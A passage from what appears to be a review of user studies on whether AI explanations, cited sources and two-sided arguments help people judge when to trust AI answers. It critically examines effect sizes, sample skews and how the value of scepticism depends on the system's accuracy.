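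*Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that examined familiarity differently. In it, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. One of the eight claims was that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. Sun's thesis on language-model explanations includes the full study as a chapter.

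One group read explanations of the verdict, which cited passages from two documents. Another read explanations of why the AI was more or less certain. A third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the AI's certainty. The researchers call this condition "no explanation", but the sentence is a placebic explanation. Everyone could open the two documents with a click.

People rated the verdict explanations as more useful than the restatement (5.12 against 4.70 out of 7). The difference was significant only for claims that were new to them (5.24 against 4.60). For claims they knew something about, the ratings were 5.04 and 4.83. This fits the idea that people value an explanation more when they can't rely on what they know. But there were also more ratings for unfamiliar claims, which makes a difference easier to detect, and a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the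 groups differ. The restatement's rating of 4.70 also suggests that people can find a text useful even when it tells them nothing new.

The explanations did not make people rely more on wrong verdicts. Participants relied on 39.5% of wrong verdicts with verdict explanations, 32.1% with explanations of certainty and 35.5% with the restatement, and the differences were not significant. The documents probably helped, since people reported using them in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and several said they had noticed errors when an explanation didn't match a document. However, explanations also replaced some of this checking. 83% of the restatement group opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who read real explanations.

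Sources help less when people think the question doesn't need any. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 online workers compared pairs of answers that a system wrote from documents it had retrieved. One answer in each pair was better because it drew on more relevant documents. People first said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. The explanations listed sources, linked statements to sources, or named aspects the answer had left out.

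People preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. That is a large improvement, but the explanations nearly revealed which answer was better. For some of the weaker answers, the explanation was that the response had no traceable origin. Asking people the same question again after giving them new information also encourages them to change their minds. Six of the 21 workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

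More surprisingly, people still did not prefer the better answer in 135 comparisons. Their comments suggest that they often liked the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical. Some dismissed sources for matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. Others relied on what they already knew, though Łajewska and Balog did not measure people's knowledge and present this only as an indication.

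### Do opposing arguments correct false trust?

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether their results support this depends on the comparison:

| Two-sided arguments compared with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| Reasoning text | −7.3 points | −7.1 points |
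| Summary | +1.7 points | −4.1 points |
| Argument for | −6.3 points | −11.1 points |

Compared with the answer alone, opposing arguments seem to make people's trust more accurate, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Compared with reasoning text, they only lower trust, since people rejected about as many additional right answers as wrong ones. Compared with the one-sided argument, they made people more sceptical of all answers, but especially of wrong ones. All these differences are within the margin of error, so the experiment can't show whether opposing arguments make trust more accurate or only lower it.

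General scepticism cost nothing in this experiment because half of the answers were wrong. If a is the share of answers that are right, then

correct judgments = a × share of right answers accepted + (1 − a) × share of wrong answers rejected

If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge 72.1% of the answers correctly with reasoning text (0.9 × 75.0 + 0.1 × 46.0) and 66.2% with two-sided arguments (0.9 × 67.7 + 0.1 × 53.1). False trust would be almost the same, at 7.4% and 7.1%. If the AI were right only 20% of the time, two-sided arguments would do better, with 56.0% against 51.8%. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a system they knew to be good, so these figures only illustrate how the value of scepticism depends on the system's accuracy.

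Showing another group the reasoning text with only a warning that many of the answers are wrong could have shown whether the content of the opposing arguments matters. If that group had rejected as many wrong answers as the people who saw two-sided arguments, and no more right ones, the arguments themselves would have added nothing.

There is reason to expect that two-sided arguments can help readers judge an answer. When the answer is wrong, the opposing argument can name the actual mistake, such as a reversed sign in a calculation, and a reader with some physics can check it. When the answer is right, the model still has to argue against it and can only produce something vague or false. Readers benefit if they can tell the two kinds of objection apart. The results partly fit this explanation. Compared with the answer alone, two-sided arguments improved judgments by 17 points among people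 who thought they might solve the problem and by 10 points among those who could not.
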